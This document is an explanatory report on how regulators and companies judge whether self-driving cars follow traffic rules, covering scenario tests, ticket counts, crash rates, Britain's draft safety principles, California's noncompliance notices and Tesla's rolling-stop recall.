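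The value judgements are in the middle column. Someone who thinks the car should wait until the ambulance crew asks it to move would write a different condition, and the same car might then pass. In Britain, the agency that tests human drivers has helped adapt its examiners' framework for self-driving cars, according to the government's consultation paper on safety principles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing self-driving cars with people who drive well enough to train as examiners. Examiners are used to judging whether a manoeuvre was sensible, which a simulator cannot do by itself.

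Scenario tests miss situations that nobody thought to include, such as a police car parked across the lane. A company that knows the scenarios in advance can also tune its software to pass them, so the tester should keep some of them secret. Simulation results also depend on values that developers chose, such as how slippery the grass is. According to the summary of responses to the British government's 2025 call for evidence, some respondents doubted that structured tests could reflect real traffic. Others recommended testing in a simulator first, then on a track and finally on real roads.

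### Counting breaches

A compliance score measures how often, and sometimes how badly, a fleet breaks the rules in real traffic, so it can reveal problems long before anyone is hurt. Respondents to the British government most often suggested monitoring breaches of traffic rules and near misses as early warning signs.

But it can't show whether obeying the rule was right. A car that waits behind the van for two days gets a perfect score, while one that crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through may lose marks. The test car that Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking in *London is the big test for driverless cars* may have broken no rules, but it was stuck in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because it couldn't determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

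The number of breaches recorded also depends on who counts them. Waymo started its service in Austin, Texas, in 2024, and by mid-July 2026 its cars had received 83 parking tickets worth $9,325, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Sixty-four were for stopping in tow-away zones. The article also lists 13 tickets for unpaid meters and nine for double parking, which brings the total to 86, so a few tickets may appear in two categories.

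The total is a poor measure of how often the cars park badly, because some badly parked cars don't get tickets and the article doesn't report how many stops the cars made. The causes of the tickets are more useful. More than three-quarters had the same cause, so the fleet probably shares a behavior that one software change could correct. But the average ticket cost about $112, and a company might decide that this is a reasonable price for picking up passengers where they want.

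### Investigating incidents

An investigator can work out why a single event happened. The timeline of the Tempe crash showed that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking, which no crash rate would have revealed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for independent investigations, and many respondents to the call for evidence wanted them to be "no-blame", meaning intended to learn rather than punish. Engineers may be more willing to explain a bad decision if the explanation won't be used against them.

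An investigation starts only when somebody notices that something went wrong. Some respondents warned that self-driving cars might not record all their own near misses. If the software never detects a child on the roadside, the car will record a near miss with that child as an uneventful drive. The child's parents may have seen what happened, which is a good reason to collect complaints from the public as well.

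Complaints also have to be read with care. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments that people in San Francisco sent to a Californian regulator. A keyword search found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes five comments about it, including one about a car that ran a stop sign. The search counted a sentence only if it contained at least two words from a list, so it could miss complaints that were worded differently.

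### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence that the cars are much safer overall in the places where they drive, but much weaker evidence about the safety of any particular manoeuvre.

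Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, so an 82% reduction leaves 180. Suppose also that the company had programmed its cars to cross the solid line at blind bends, and they had done so 10,000 times. At the 1 in 10,000 chance of injury assumed earlier, this would cause about one of the 180 crashes. Without it, there would have been 179, a reduction of 82.1%. Nobody could detect that difference in the statistics, even though crossing the line was 1,000 times as likely to injure someone as driving on the empty verge.

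Many bad decisions never appear in crash statistics. Driving across someone's lawn injures nobody, and neither does passing a school bus if the children happen to stay on the pavement. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, mentions that as many as five Waymo cars in Austin blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting. A crash rate also combines data from many software versions. Waymo's 270 million miles, for example, include the months after the August 2025 update that led some of its cars to drive past school buses.

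California's response to the closed lanes and the police blockade shows how a regulator can judge a manoeuvre separately from a car's average safety record. On 11 November 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, so a regulator that considered only injuries would have had no reason to act yet. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

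However, human drivers will make some of the trips lost to the ban. If Waymo's cars are also safer than people on freeways, which the overall figure doesn't establish, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. That is a reason to keep such a ban short, but not a good reason to leave cars on a road where they can't reliably recognise a closed lane.

### Britain's draft principles

In Britain, the government will have to assess a self-driving car before it can carry people without a driver. The 2024 Act requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which the transport secretary must consider when authorising a vehicle and when reviewing the whole fleet's performance each year. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the final statement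 for approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). No final text had appeared by early December.

The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the draft sets the standard at exactly that level. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. It also points out that a planned United Nations regulation uses the "careful and competent" standard, and that requiring a higher one could delay the safety benefits.

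The public may want self-driving cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a car that was as safe as such a driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a car that was slightly safer and reached three-quarters for one that was much safer.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it. Suppose careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles. A trial fleet that is exactly as safe has a probability of e^(−m) of driving m million miles without one. After 100,000 miles that probability is about 90%, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the fleet is safe. The probability falls to 5% after about 3 million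 miles.

Instead, the draft describes how a car should behave. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the van.

| A self-driving car should | At the blocked lane, this could mean |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Crossing the solid line only where rule 129 allows it |
| 2. Keep control at all times | Staying off soft ground |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Allowing for an unseen car behind the bend |
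| 4. Adapt to the road and the weather | Treating wet grass differently from dry grass |
| 5. Behave predictably | Signalling before moving onto the verge |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Not shifting risk onto the children who live beside the bend |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | Stopping for anyone on the grass |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Following a police officer's directions |
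| 9. Operate only within its design limits | Staying off the verge if nobody designed the car to drive on grass |
| 10. Take account of the place where it operates | Recognising British verges and road markings |

None of the ten principles mentions delay or property damage. A car could wait behind the van for two days and still satisfy all ten. Only the principle about traffic law would clearly rule out driving on the lawn.

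The draft also does not specify when a car may justifiably break a traffic rule. Exceptions already in the law or the Highway Code, such as rule 129, still apply. The harder case is a child who runs into the road beside an empty pavement. The first principle would keep the car off the pavement, while the third calls for "contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. The draft does not rank its ten principles. This gives the transport secretary room for judgement, but a developer still has to decide which principle takes priority, and the Law Commissions' respondents had already disagreed about that in 2018.

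The tenth principle also limits the evidence a company can use to show that its car is safe. If the company compares the car with human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. So the company couldn't defend an illegal manoeuvre by showing that plenty of people do the same. If it's unclear whether a manoeuvre is legal, as with driving on some verges, somebody would have to settle that before deciding which drivers to include in the comparison.

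ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft. ITS UK represents transport technology companies, which generally prefer broad principles to detailed rules because broad principles allow a wider range of designs.

### Eighty responses and six workshops

The call for evidence that preceded the draft received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers. Highway authorities usually have to repair damaged verges, but only one responded. No disability group did.

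Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low for machines that never get tired, while others thought it realistically balanced safety and early deployment. Many wanted companies to report near misses, but several industry respondents said the figures would be neither useful nor practical. Critics of the approval process said it relied too much on safety arguments written by the manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. Respondents agreed much more about fairness. Of the 59 who answered that question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and the draft's sixth principle is accordingly that no group should face a disproportionate increase in risk.

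The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk with 84 people, 45 of whom drove. The participants could question experts and discuss road scenarios before they gave their views. They agreed that a driver who breaks rules along the way is not careful and competent just because they get from A to B without incident. By that standard, crash rates alone aren't enough to judge a self-driving car.

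The participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. They wanted the government to set it and an independent body to check it, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Some of their descriptions of good driving conflicted. Drivers in Leicester said a competent driver could deal with "grey areas" and unusual events, while non-drivers in Norfolk said good driving included parking without mounting the pavement. A car that uses the verge might look competent to the first group and careless to the second. The workshops were too small to represent the country, but they included people who are more likely to encounter self-driving cars as pedestrians than as passengers.

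### How to cite a car without a driver

The United States relies more on correcting problems after cars are on the road. Federal regulators don't approve driving software in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. Waymo changed its software through this process after its cars had driven into closed lanes. States decide where driverless cars may operate, and California used that power for its freeway ban. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how such cars behave on the road.

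Police had a more basic problem, because a traffic ticket normally goes to the driver. Austin issues parking tickets to the vehicle, so Waymo pays them like any other owner. For moving violations, California introduced the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" on 1 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the notice can cover any traffic violation an officer observes while the automated system is driving, such as an illegal U-turn or passing a stopped school bus.

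California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the company.
3. The company forwards it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the incident as dangerous.

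A company that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit. The memo doesn't mention a fine for the violation itself, so the notice works more like an incident report than a ticket. That may suit a fleet better, because a fine of a few hundred dollars hardly affects a large company, though a human driver learns something from it. A regulator that receives ten notices about the same manoeuvre can require a change in every car.

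A notice still records only that an officer thought the car broke a law. If a car in California drove on the grass to let an ambulance through, an officer could write a notice, and the department would have to judge whether the manoeuvre was justified. An officer would not write one for a car that blocked the ambulance by staying where it was, unless staying there also broke a law.

### Tesla's rolling stops

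In October 2020, Tesla introduced a feature that let some of its cars roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, which needs a human driver to supervise it, so these were not self-driving cars in the strict sense. According to the recall report Tesla later filed with NHTSA, a car could roll through only if it was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

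This exception was carefully limited, similar to the invented rule for verges, but the law requires a full stop. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians at the junctions where Tesla's feature operated had reason to expect a full stop, and no legislature had agreed to change the rule. Tesla could have argued that the feature saved time at little risk, but both objections would hold even if that were true. The feature was easy to challenge because somebody had explicitly written it into the software. If a network learned to roll through stop signs from recordings of human drivers, there would be no such feature for a regulator to find, and the company might not know about the behavior either.

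Switching off one feature didn't end the problem. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars whose software could, among other things, still enter a junction without coming to a complete stop. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. The software was still under investigation when Bonifield (2026) reported on California's new rules in *California driverless vehicles traffic tickets*, shortly before the rules took effect.

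The two kinds of violation call for different responses. Tesla chose to allow rolling stops, so the regulator could object to that choice. Presumably no one chose to let a car run a red light, so when one does, the regulator has to find out what the software got wrong and whether the human supervisor had a fair chance to intervene.

### Who should decide

Engineers know best which rules a car can follow. A rule that allows driving only on firm ground is useless if the car's sensors can't distinguish firm ground from mud, no matter how many people have approved it. Engineers therefore have a strong claim to decide how the software measures things, but they have no special insight into how much a council should tolerate.

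Companies can argue that they are responsible for what their cars do and can correct mistakes fastest. In 2026, Waymo updated every driverless car in its fleet within weeks of the incidents in closed lanes, while Parliament won't approve even general principles for Britain until 2027. A company also has records from every trip. However, it earns money when its cars are moving and doesn't pay for the grass they wear down unless someone bills it.

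An owner has a good claim to decide when the consequences fall mainly on the owner. Someone who has just bought a car may not want it to risk getting stuck in a muddy verge to save ten minutes, and the manufacturer could offer a setting that keeps it on the carriageway. The people behind would have to wait longer, as they would behind a cautious human driver. A setting that makes the car more likely to drive on other people's grass is much harder to justify.

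The workshop participants preferred to have regulators approve the rules. Regulators can apply the same rule to every company, demand evidence that the public never sees, and answer to ministers whom voters can remove. However, officials in a national ministry are unlikely to know local details, such as which verge floods in winter or where children play.

The best argument for involving the public is that people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. Some San Francisco residents in Nordhoff's study complained that companies were experimenting on them without their consent. Wolmar notes that the national government, rather than London's transport authority, is setting the timetable for driverless cars in the city. He welcomes the call for more local accountability in the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Under local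 control, though, residents of each street might want self-driving cars to use verges on other streets, and a car can't easily follow a different policy every few hundred metres unless the policies are on its map.

These claims conflict less if the decision is divided. Legislators or a national regulator could decide whether cars may use verges, and set limits that no company may relax, such as staying off grass with people on it. The highway authority could choose the waiting time, close particular verges, and supply the waiting time and closures as map data. Engineers would work out how to meet those limits, owners could choose stricter ones, and the company would be responsible for the result. No group would then have to approve every line of code, and the company could not settle the whole question by choosing a number.

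### What companies should publish

None of this works unless outsiders know the rule. A company should publish it in ordinary language, with the waiting time, the speed limit, the exceptions and the name of whoever approved it. It should also publish the scenario test results, including the failures, and report how often its cars use verges, how far they drive in total and what went wrong. When the rule changes, the company should say when and why, so that nobody judges the new version by the old one's record.

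Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Rivals could copy their methods, and people who know exactly when a car gives way can exploit it. But a company can explain when its cars drive onto grass without revealing how they recognise it, and the tester can publish results while holding back some scenes for the next test. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a podcast episode by the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, criticises Tesla for seeking secrecy around its safety filings.

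Most people will never read such documents. Participants in the British workshops said much the same of safety data, but they still trusted a company more if the data were available. The council could make more practical use of the rule about verges. If it knew that cars would start using the grass after ten minutes, it could ask for a longer wait before any damage was done.
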